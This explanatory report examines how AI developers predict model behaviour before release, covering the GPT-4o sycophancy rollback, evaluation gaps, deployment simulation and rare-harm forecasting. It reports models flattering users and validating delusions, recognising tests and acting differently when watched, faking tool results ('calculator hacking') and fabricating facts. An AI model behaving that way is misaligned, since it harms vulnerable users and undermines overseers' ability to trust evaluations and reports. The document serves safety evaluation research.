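An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' thumbs score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs have a weight of w and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are

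candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

The two are equal when w is one third. Training favours the candid reply below that value and the flattering one above it, even though the primary signal hasn't changed. Two changes that each shifted 20 percent of the weight towards pleasing users would be harmless separately but would cross the threshold together.

User feedback may not be the main source of sycophancy in language models. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. Before any training on people's preferences, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they were afterwards. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This training used a different method from OpenAI's, so the result doesn't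 contradict the company's explanation for a sudden increase. But it suggests that removing the thumbs signal would still leave a good deal of sycophancy.

### What each check could detect

OpenAI's offline evaluations used fixed sets of prompts to check whether an update had made ChatGPT worse in maths, coding, chat, personality or general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of these tests specifically tracked sycophancy.

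The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested whether a malicious user could get the model to do direct harm. In a sycophantic exchange, the user usually means no harm and may be the person harmed. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. Those tests could catch a dangerous answer to a direct question, but probably not steady encouragement of a bad idea.

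Expert spot checks, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", were the most likely to catch the sycophancy, because experienced staff talked freely with the model and didn't have to decide in advance what to look for. Some testers said the update felt slightly off, but according to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style.

Employees gave the New York Times a different account. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had created a chat channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy, which would mean the testers had identified the problem by name.

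The last check was an A/B test. OpenAI gave each of several candidate versions to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of a version known as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI had to decide whether its testers' impressions were enough reason to hold back HH, a version with good results. It launched HH because of the positive signals from users.

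Sycophancy was an omitted driver in the strict sense because OpenAI knew about the risk but had no deployment evaluation that tracked it. The company had discussed the risk for some time, and its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. Its research on related problems such as emotional reliance was not part of the release process either. A test would not have been hard to find, since Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists two public test sets.

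### Release and rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was flattering them absurdly. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law also cites reports that ChatGPT praised a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls.

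By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday 28 April it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The rollback restored GG, a version from late March. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, but the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose the version's gains in maths, science and coding. So the company again accepted a known fault to keep benefits it had measured, though this time the fault was milder.

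The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. HH was in general use for less than five days, so it is unlikely to explain most of these cases. The cases also can't show how often the chatbot was the cause, but they do show why flattery from a chatbot can be harmful.

### Why users' approval was misleading

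OpenAI weighed a measured benefit against a concern it had not measured. The measurement was also biased in favour of the update, because users tend to approve of sycophantic responses. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then counted the same kind of ratings in the trial, so the trial was not an independent check.

Suppose OpenAI had put the chance that HH was markedly more sycophantic at 10 percent. Suppose also that a sycophantic version would win the trial 80 percent of the time and a sound one 50 percent. After a win, the chance that the version is sycophantic is

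(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 15 percent

The good trial result should have made OpenAI slightly more worried about sycophancy, provided that flattery makes a version more likely to win. A larger trial would have measured approval more precisely, but flattery could still have raised that approval. With invented numbers, if testers would call a sycophantic version "off" 60 percent of the time and a sound one 10 percent of the time, their warning raises the chance of sycophancy from about 15 percent to 52 percent.

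How often users returned was also a poor guide to whether they benefited. Yang and colleagues cite research showing that sycophantic models promote dependence, which could bring people back every day. In a study that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began in 2024, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use it more, but the finding is still a reason not to treat heavier use as proof of benefit.

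A small trial also includes very few of the people most at risk. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial of 10,000 people would include about seven of them, while ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time would include about 350,000. Even if the update had badly affected all seven, the average approval score would hardly have changed, and some of them might have given the update a thumbs-up.

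The best defence of the launch is that OpenAI could reverse it. The company took most users off HH within days, whereas NASA could not recall Columbia after launch. Releasing software and watching what happens is often reasonable. However, OpenAI went from a small trial to all its users in two days, and it found the fault quickly because the flattery was crude enough for users to mock. GG, which was less obviously sycophantic, had been in use for about a month without a rollback.

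### What a reasonable rule would have required

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025), a blog post about OpenAI's statement, argues that the company's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and the user trial over the expert testers. That is right about this launch, but a rule that let any tester's unease stop a release would be too strict, because some of what feels wrong to an expert is a matter of taste.

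A better rule would require staff to test an update before release whenever they suspect that it encourages behaviour the company's own rules discourage. They would compare the old and new versions on that behaviour directly, and approval from users would not replace the comparison. The testers' warning was a reason to run this test, and the new thumbs signal was reason enough on its own because people were well known to prefer agreeable answers.

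The test could have been small. Suppose the old version gave sycophantic replies to 20 percent of a set of prompts and OpenAI wanted to detect an increase to 30 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each version would need about

7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1² = 290 prompts

The public test sets might not have been enough, because they mostly measured whether a model agreed with a user's opinions or errors, not whether it praised terrible business plans. But the testers could have written prompts based on the conversations that bothered them. If the result was unclear, OpenAI could have kept the existing version for another week or two, and users would have lost very little. European regulators had a much harder choice in 2010, when thousands of flights were grounded each day they waited for evidence on volcanic ash.

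### New release checks and what they measure

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, announce even subtle updates and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before launch. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that the company had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them.

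OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the safety report for its next main model, gives some evidence of improvement. OpenAI had scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of messages that could provoke sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's standard version 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69 percent less common with GPT-5 for free users and 75 percent less common for paying ones. Probably the most important improvement is that OpenAI was measuring sycophancy in its user tests as well as approval.

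But training against a sycophancy score can again leave sycophancy undetected. If the evaluation uses a similar score, a model can do well by avoiding only what the scorer recognises as sycophancy. Measurements by outsiders are therefore a useful check.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the public ChatGPT interface. In 20-turn conversations, another language model played a user with conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudo-scientific ideas. Human graders recorded every instance of sycophancy and rated its strength from 1 to 3. GPT-4o averaged 1.66 points per turn and GPT-5 averaged 0.78. The paper describes GPT-5's result as nearly one sycophantic act per turn, but the frequency may be lower because an act rated 2 or 3 adds that many points. The study was small and its graders agreed only moderately, but it supports OpenAI's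 claim of an improvement.

It also found that results depended on how the researchers accessed the model. Most researchers use an API, a connection meant for software developers, because it is easier to automate. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT interface. Within two months, GPT-5's API results went from about ten times more negative behaviour than positive to mostly positive, so a score may soon become outdated even if the model's name stays the same.

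*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026), a much larger study, mostly found the opposite. It collected 57,000 responses from newer versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek to Reddit posts asking whether the poster had behaved badly. The consumer versions were generally more sycophantic than the API versions. The largest odds ratio was 7.56, which would raise a rate of 40 percent to 83 percent. But DeepSeek told both sides of the same conflict that they were in the right in 82.3 percent of cases through the API and only 43 percent in its consumer version.

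Applying a result from the API to the chatbot people use therefore requires a transfer model, and no single correction would work for every model. Results also depend on the choice of test. Klem and Peters note that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic of a group of models on one benchmark and the least on another. A developer that promises to test for sycophancy still has to specify which kind it means and test the product in the form users will get.

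The commercial pressure also remains. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

### Long conversations

Testing single replies for sycophancy would still leave out another cause of failure, the length of the conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might first direct a user to a suicide hotline but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its rules. That month, the parents of a California teenager sued the company; the teenager had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

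The danger had already appeared in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing search engine, which used OpenAI's technology, made threats and declared its love for a journalist in long conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the episode prompted a discussion inside OpenAI about how such models might manipulate people.

Short tests understate the risk of a long conversation because the risk accumulates with each reply and the safeguards may weaken along the way. Suppose each reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. Over 200 replies, the chance of at least one dangerous reply is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. If the safeguards weaken and the risk rises to 1 in 100 per reply after the first 100 replies, the chance is about 67 percent. A test of only the opening replies would show a risk of 1 in 1,000 per reply in both cases.

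Kirgis and colleagues found a similar effect in the conversations they ran. GPT-4o referred users to outside help most often around the fourth turn, then less and less, while GPT-5 rarely did so at first but did so more often as the conversation went on. Their rates over all 20 turns were similar, but a test that stopped after four would have made GPT-4o look safer. Many real users go far beyond 20 turns in one session.

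In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to its slower reasoning models. The next month, it reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. It also claimed over 95 percent reliability on a set of difficult long conversations it had built, but did not say whether that figure referred to replies or to whole conversations. If each reply is safe 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, a conversation with 20 replies has a 64 percent chance of including an unsafe one.

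A person can also reveal a risk gradually over several chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry serious warning signs from one chat to the next for a limited time. The same update improved safe responses within long conversations by 50 percent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16 percent in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so these gains don't show how many unsafe responses remain.

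OpenAI could also have capped the length of conversations until it had evidence that its safeguards worked in long ones. Instead, it reminded users to take breaks. A cap could cut off someone in distress, and users could get around it by opening a new chat. Capping only conversations that show warning signs, and handing those users over to a person or a crisis service, might avoid the first problem, but it depends on detecting those signs.

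By September 2026 the tests had become more realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes extended conversations with simulated users who respond to what the model writes. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The score is the share of messages that follow OpenAI's policies. If violations were independent, even a score of 99 percent would leave about a 40 percent chance of at least one violation in a 50-reply conversation. OpenAI designed the simulated users to be difficult and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Estimating the rates in ordinary use before release requires tests closer to real traffic, such as a simulated deployment.

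## Predicting a language model's behaviour in use before release

OpenAI updated GPT-4o without a release test for sycophancy. A developer that does test for such a fault still has to estimate how often it will occur once millions of people use the model, because a test score doesn't give that rate. Researchers have tried to forecast the rate by replaying past conversations with the new model and by extrapolating from the riskiest prompts in a small sample. Both methods depend on people continuing to use the model in much the same way.

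### Why a test score is not a forecast

Developers choose most safety test prompts because they are hard or because a failure would be severe. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, for example, are real user messages that made earlier models misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares scores on this set with rates in real use for the reasoning models of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 21 percent of the harassment prompts, but only about 0.063 percent of its replies to ordinary users contained harassment. Because the set is designed to find failures, its failure rate is not a forecast of the rate in real use.

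The test score and the rate of unsafe replies in use often don't rise and fall together. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, unsafe replies to test prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8 to 4.1 percent, while the rate in use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000. On extremism, every model scored 0.0 percent unsafe, so the test could not detect the rise in use from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

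Models can also recognise tests. Williams and colleagues, all at OpenAI, showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from every traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. It seems to have recognised most of the tests by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In tests for scheming and cheating, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned oversight in 62 to 76 percent of cases, compared with 0.12 percent in real use. Developers therefore can't assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in real use, though recognising a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour.

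In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term *evaluation gap* to mean that results before release do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. They cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. A developer who checked only those benchmarks would have seen no reason to withhold the models.

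They also cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores gave some unsafe or ambiguous replies across more than 300,000 real interactions. This is weaker evidence of a gap, because the number of bad replies matters and almost any system would produce some in 300,000.

Even a good test goes out of date as people find new uses for a model and new ways to phrase the same requests. Bengio and colleagues note that people have got round safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

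### What a clean test result supports

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets out three conditions for inferring a model's behaviour in use from a test. The test must include enough samples to tell a real difference from chance. Its prompts must represent those the model will receive in use. The result must also hold for prompts outside the test, because a model may have learned to refuse certain wordings without learning to avoid the harm.

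The sample size needed depends on how rare the harm is. Suppose someone is unsure whether a model's harm rate is p or half of p, and then sees n prompts in a row without a failure. The odds on the higher rate are multiplied by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If p is 1 percent, a clean result multiplies the odds by 0.073, which cuts them by a factor of about 14. If p is 0.1 percent, it multiplies them by 0.77, which should hardly change anyone's mind. To cut the odds tenfold when p is 0.01 percent, a developer would need about 46,000 prompts. Safety benchmarks can therefore be good evidence about common harms, so Kaur rejects the view that they are close to worthless, but they are far too small to be good evidence about rare ones.

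These figures assume that prompts are independent, but many benchmarks contain variations on a few templates. If each template has ten variants whose results have a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is smaller by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then be equivalent to about 274 independent ones.

Adding more prompts of the same kind would not make a test representative of use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This difference is partly intended, since the benchmarks imitate attackers and the queries came from ordinary users. But finding no failures on one mix of prompts does not by itself put an upper limit on the failure rate on another, so the developer needs either a transfer model that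 relates test results to use or a test built from real use.

### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues take the second approach. Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and OpenAI is preparing to release GPT-5.4. The researchers sample user messages uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2. They delete everything after each sampled message, and GPT-5.4 writes the next reply. If the sampled message is the user's fifth in a conversation about a tax form, GPT-5.4 receives the first four exchanges, with GPT-5.2's replies, and answers the fifth message.

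An automated audit first searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed. The team adds any new kinds to its categories and finalises the grading instructions for each category. A language model grader (GPT-5 Thinking) then processes every conversation and classifies whether the last reply belongs in a category. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. After release, the team runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compares the resulting rates with the forecast.

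To avoid forecasting a rate of exactly zero, the team estimates each rate as

(K + ½) / (N + 1)

where K is the number of flagged replies and N the number graded. No cases in 100,000 replies therefore gives a forecast of about 0.5 per 100,000.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team removed identifying details. The study excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and API use, so its forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic.

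The 20 categories range from hate and harassment to inventing the results of a web search. None is specifically for sycophancy. The closest are encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing delusional beliefs, so testing GPT-4o for these categories before its release might still have missed absurd praise for a bad business plan, unless the audit had found it.

### How the forecasts compared with real use

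The forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from nearly exact to badly wrong. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated or invented tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
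| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best in the first row. Misstated tool results tripled, and anyone who assumed the new model would behave like the old one would have missed the increase. The largest error, in the last row, was for calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic with its web browser tool while acting as though it had carried out a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

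OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's own summary, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases it studied. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 15 or 6.7. OpenAI adds that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger.

Deployment simulation did much better than the Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among the harms that both methods covered, 13 rates changed by at least half over three releases. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them and the Challenging Prompts for seven. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent interval for the simulation's accuracy runs from 64 percent to almost 100 percent. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were on extremism, where their score never changed. The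 simulation's lead was much narrower when smaller changes were included, with 20 of 27 cases right against 16 for the Challenging Prompts.

The simulation did less well against a simpler method, which assumes that rates will not change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's predictions were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its overall score was slightly worse. It did better where rates had changed a lot, coming closer in eight of 11 such categories. Those are the important categories, but nobody knows before release which ones they will be.

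The timing also weakens the evidence. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. OpenAI's summary calls the forecasts pre-registered, but this is only partly true of the revised ones. Only the March forecasts were made entirely before release, and overall they did slightly worse than assuming no change. Their lead over the Challenging Prompts could easily have been luck (p = 0.13, a 13 percent chance of so large a lead if neither method were better).

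The method's lead over the older test has a p-value of 0.047 in the final analysis, but Williams and colleagues say this should not count as confirmation because they had corrected errors after seeing the results. One error, which they disclosed, had made their method look better: someone had copied the old rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The method looks promising for large changes, but it has yet to show a clear advantage in forecasts made entirely before a release. There should be more forecasts to judge it by, since OpenAI also estimated rates on a sample of user traffic before releasing GPT-5.5.

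### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because users send the new model different messages, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate the two, the team simulated GPT-5.4 on users' real conversations with that model. This made the mix of messages right, so any remaining error had to come from the simulation.

Most of the largest errors came from flaws in the simulation. Without them, the worst prediction for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects that it generated replies with different software from that used to serve real users, and says it has since fixed this. This is encouraging, because software is easier to correct than a wrong guess about how people will behave. But GPT-5.4 was a modest step from GPT-5.2, so the small error from changes in use is weak evidence of how large that error would be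 for a release that gives people something new to do.

GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. According to a reply beneath the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models also suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, and this happens in real use too. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. A simulation in which every tool worked might therefore arouse less suspicion than real use and miss some misbehaviour.

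Outsiders can use public data to try a less accurate version of the method. The team repeated its forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers contributed to in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified the better of two models in 64 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These forecasts are too rough for a close decision, but an outside auditor could use them to check whether a company's published rates are plausible.

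### What the simulation cannot see

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. If people held a billion conversations with the model, the failure would happen about 100 times.

The method also covers only one reply at a time. If a new model is more flattering, its users may confide in it more or argue with it less, and their next messages will differ from any in the sample. The team found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but those experiments were preliminary. I would hesitate to use single replies to predict harm that builds up over weeks.

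The forecast for emotional reliance, which is that kind of harm, was three times too low, although the cause may lie elsewhere.

Every rate also depends on the grader, which for some categories has to read the model's written reasoning. For instance, it flags a fabricated fact when the reasoning indicates that the model had grounds to think the statement false. If future models write down less of their reasoning, the measured rate could fall even though users receive just as many fabrications. Graders can also overcount violations. A low score for GPT-5.5 on hateful content turned out to come from requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's rules allow.

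Tools are the hardest part to simulate. A coding agent, a model that does software tasks by itself, may make hundreds of tool calls in one job, and each can depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, giving the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

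With this help, a judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Without it, the judge chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time. But GPT-5.4 was both simulator and judge, so the judge may have missed the simulator's mistakes. More direct evidence is that simulated GPT-5.4 sessions had misbehaviour rates similar to those of its real sessions.

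Simpler simulations leave more out. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a system for testing customer service agents before release. When an agent calls a tool that would change something, the system returns an invented response. It caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration, but it could not test delays, lasting changes to records or side effects in the systems behind the tools. An agent that passed could still issue the same refund twice if the real payment system was slow to confirm the first.

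### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A single reply to a test prompt shows only whether the model failed that time. A developer can learn more about rare failures by estimating the prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that any one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A prompt that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 usually looks safe in an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000.

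Most of the danger often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. To predict how extreme, the team converts each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and spreads very small probabilities out. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, suggests that the top of many distributions follows one of a few standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape known as Gumbel. The logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ then falls along a straight line, aψ + b, where a is negative. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that one query in n will exceed:

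ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Converted back into a probability, Q(n), this becomes

−ln Q(n) = C / nᵏ

with C = e^(b/a) and k = −1/a. Each time n grows tenfold, the logarithm of the probability shrinks by the same proportion.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10,000. The value of −ln Q has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third, and the forecast is that it will keep falling by a third. (The real method would use ten points instead of two.)

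| One query in | −ln Q | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 0.065 |

The worst of a million queries should therefore produce the behaviour in about one in 15 replies. In an ordinary test with one reply to each of the 1,000 queries, the behaviour would almost certainly not have appeared.

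Many queries that each have a small chance of causing a failure can also add up to a large risk, as can many replies in a long conversation. A million queries, each with an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, give a 63 percent chance of at least one failure.

### How accurate the extrapolation was

The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, generated queries designed to get the company's Claude models to give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the team used 900 queries to forecast the worst result from 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes and models, 72 percent were that close.

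The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, which suggests that some forecasts were far off. Many of these misses must have been between two tiny probabilities, because the average absolute difference was below 0.02. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the most extreme ones, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the Gumbel method. For a release decision, the Gumbel method's lower rate of underestimates may matter more than its smaller average error, because underestimating the risk can lead a developer to approve a dangerous model.

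The method also worked fairly well outside deliberate misuse. The team wrote 100,000 sets of instructions like those businesses give a model, such as to act as a health assistant. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. But a model that picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question may still act differently when it has real tools.

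Most of these tests calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. Researchers can do this without waiting for the model to write it, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Harmful instructions can be worded in many ways, so estimating their total probability means sampling replies. The team did this on a smaller scale, with 100 or 500 replies per query, and in 75 percent of cases correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce such instructions more than half the time. But 500 replies cannot reliably reveal a probability of 1 in a million, so for open-ended behaviour the method has to start from queries that already produce it fairly often.

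Jones and colleagues' largest simulated deployments had 500,000 queries, and their forecasts of the worst query stopped at 90,000. They expect the line to continue to billions of queries, but a slight bend beyond the tested range would change the answer a great deal.

Kaur calculates that if a harm occurs less than about once in 70,000 prompts, a benchmark of 100,000 prompts with no failures can't halve the odds that the harm rate is the higher of the two rates being compared. Jones and colleagues avoid that limit by measuring probabilities instead of counting failures, but they have to assume that the most extreme queries follow the fitted curve and that the test queries come from the same mix as the queries in use.

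A small change in the mix of queries can make the forecast wrong. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of a new kind, absent from the sample, and fails 1 time in 100. A million queries would include 100 of these, with a 63 percent chance of at least one failure, however low a risk the curve fitted to the other queries predicts. Attackers will look for such queries. Jones and colleagues did not test such shifts, but they suggest drawing the sample from past use or a small trial, and updating the forecast as new queries arrive during deployment.

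### When a known use lies outside both methods

Suppose a developer has the first model that can work alone for many hours. The developer has no past sessions of that length to replay and no representative sample of queries from which to extrapolate. The developer knows that people will use the model this way, so autonomous work of this length is an omitted driver, and a forecast of low risk in chat does not estimate the risk it adds.

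Even if the rate measured in chat also applied to agents, it could be too high for long tasks. OpenAI expects its simulation to measure rates as low as one in 200,000 messages. If an agent misbehaves at that rate per action and takes 500 actions in a task, about one task in 400 will go wrong. That might be acceptable when the agent is drafting reports, but not when it can delete a company's records. The calculation also treats the actions as independent, although an agent that makes an early mistake may build on it for hours.

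The developer can release the model for chat based on the forecasts and keep long tasks switched off, much as the NTSB wanted aircraft approved only for the icing conditions in which they had been shown to be safe. To learn about long tasks, it can run them in a closed environment, then let a few employees use the model under close monitoring, with limited permissions and reversible actions. Later simulations could replay these sessions, as OpenAI did when it used employees' coding sessions with GPT-5.4 to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.5.

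Internal use of a model can do damage before the developer has enough sessions to measure the risk. In 2026 OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model and later restored it in a limited form. Employees also give a model different work than the public does and may notice trouble sooner, so a good internal record would not justify opening long tasks to everyone at once. Before each extension to longer tasks or more users, the developer could publish the failure rates it expects and then compare them with the actual rates. If its forecasts for two-hour tasks turned out badly wrong, the developer would have little reason to trust its forecasts for tasks lasting a day.

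## Rules and calculations for deciding with a known gap

A developer that keeps long tasks switched off until it has evidence about them is setting its own operating limit. Nuclear operators in the United States have written rules for such decisions. The most detailed are in the NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (NUREG-1855), by Drouin and colleagues. In August 2026, its web page still listed the 2017 revision as the latest.

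### Screening, bounding or modelling the missing part

Suppose an operator wants to make a change at a nuclear plant whose risk assessment leaves out floods. Under NUREG-1855, the operator can first try to screen floods out by showing that they add too little risk to matter. Sometimes an argument is enough, for instance that no flood can get close enough to affect the plant. But the operator can't screen out a hazard just because the plant meets its design basis, since a calculation might still show a substantial risk. For example, Fukushima Daiichi's licensed tsunami height was not evidence that the risk from higher waves was negligible.

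If the operator can't justify leaving an event out of the model by argument, it can use numerical limits. It can leave out an event that starts an accident less than once in 100 million years. It can also leave out one that occurs less than once in a million years if the event is rare compared with the plant's other risks and at least two sets of safety equipment would have to fail independently before the core was damaged. A tsunami at Fukushima would have failed the second test even on TEPCO's most optimistic estimate of once in a million years, because one flood could disable nearly all the equipment together.

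Drouin and colleagues add two safeguards against screening out too much. Each accident sequence that an analyst drops should contribute less than 1 percent of the core damage frequency for its hazard, and all the dropped sequences together less than 5 percent. Without the combined limit, an analyst could split a large risk into twenty sequences of 0.9 percent each and drop 18 percent of the total. The analyst must also check smaller and more frequent versions of the hazard, because a 100-year flood may matter even if the largest possible flood is rare enough to ignore.

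A bounding analysis has to use the worst value for both the frequency of an event and its consequences. For fires, an analyst might assume that every fire in a room destroys everything in it and that the sprinklers never work. The analysis also has to cover the full range of conditions. An analysis of broken pipes between 8 and 24 inches wide is not bounding if a smaller or larger break could be worse. NASA's ground tests of Orion's heat shield had this weakness because they left out moderate heating.

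The worst case also has to be credible, meaning that relevant experts could believe it and it has a sound technical basis. This requirement keeps the analysis from becoming absurd, but it limits the protection to what experts can imagine. Before 2011, that did not include a magnitude 9 earthquake in the Japan Trench.

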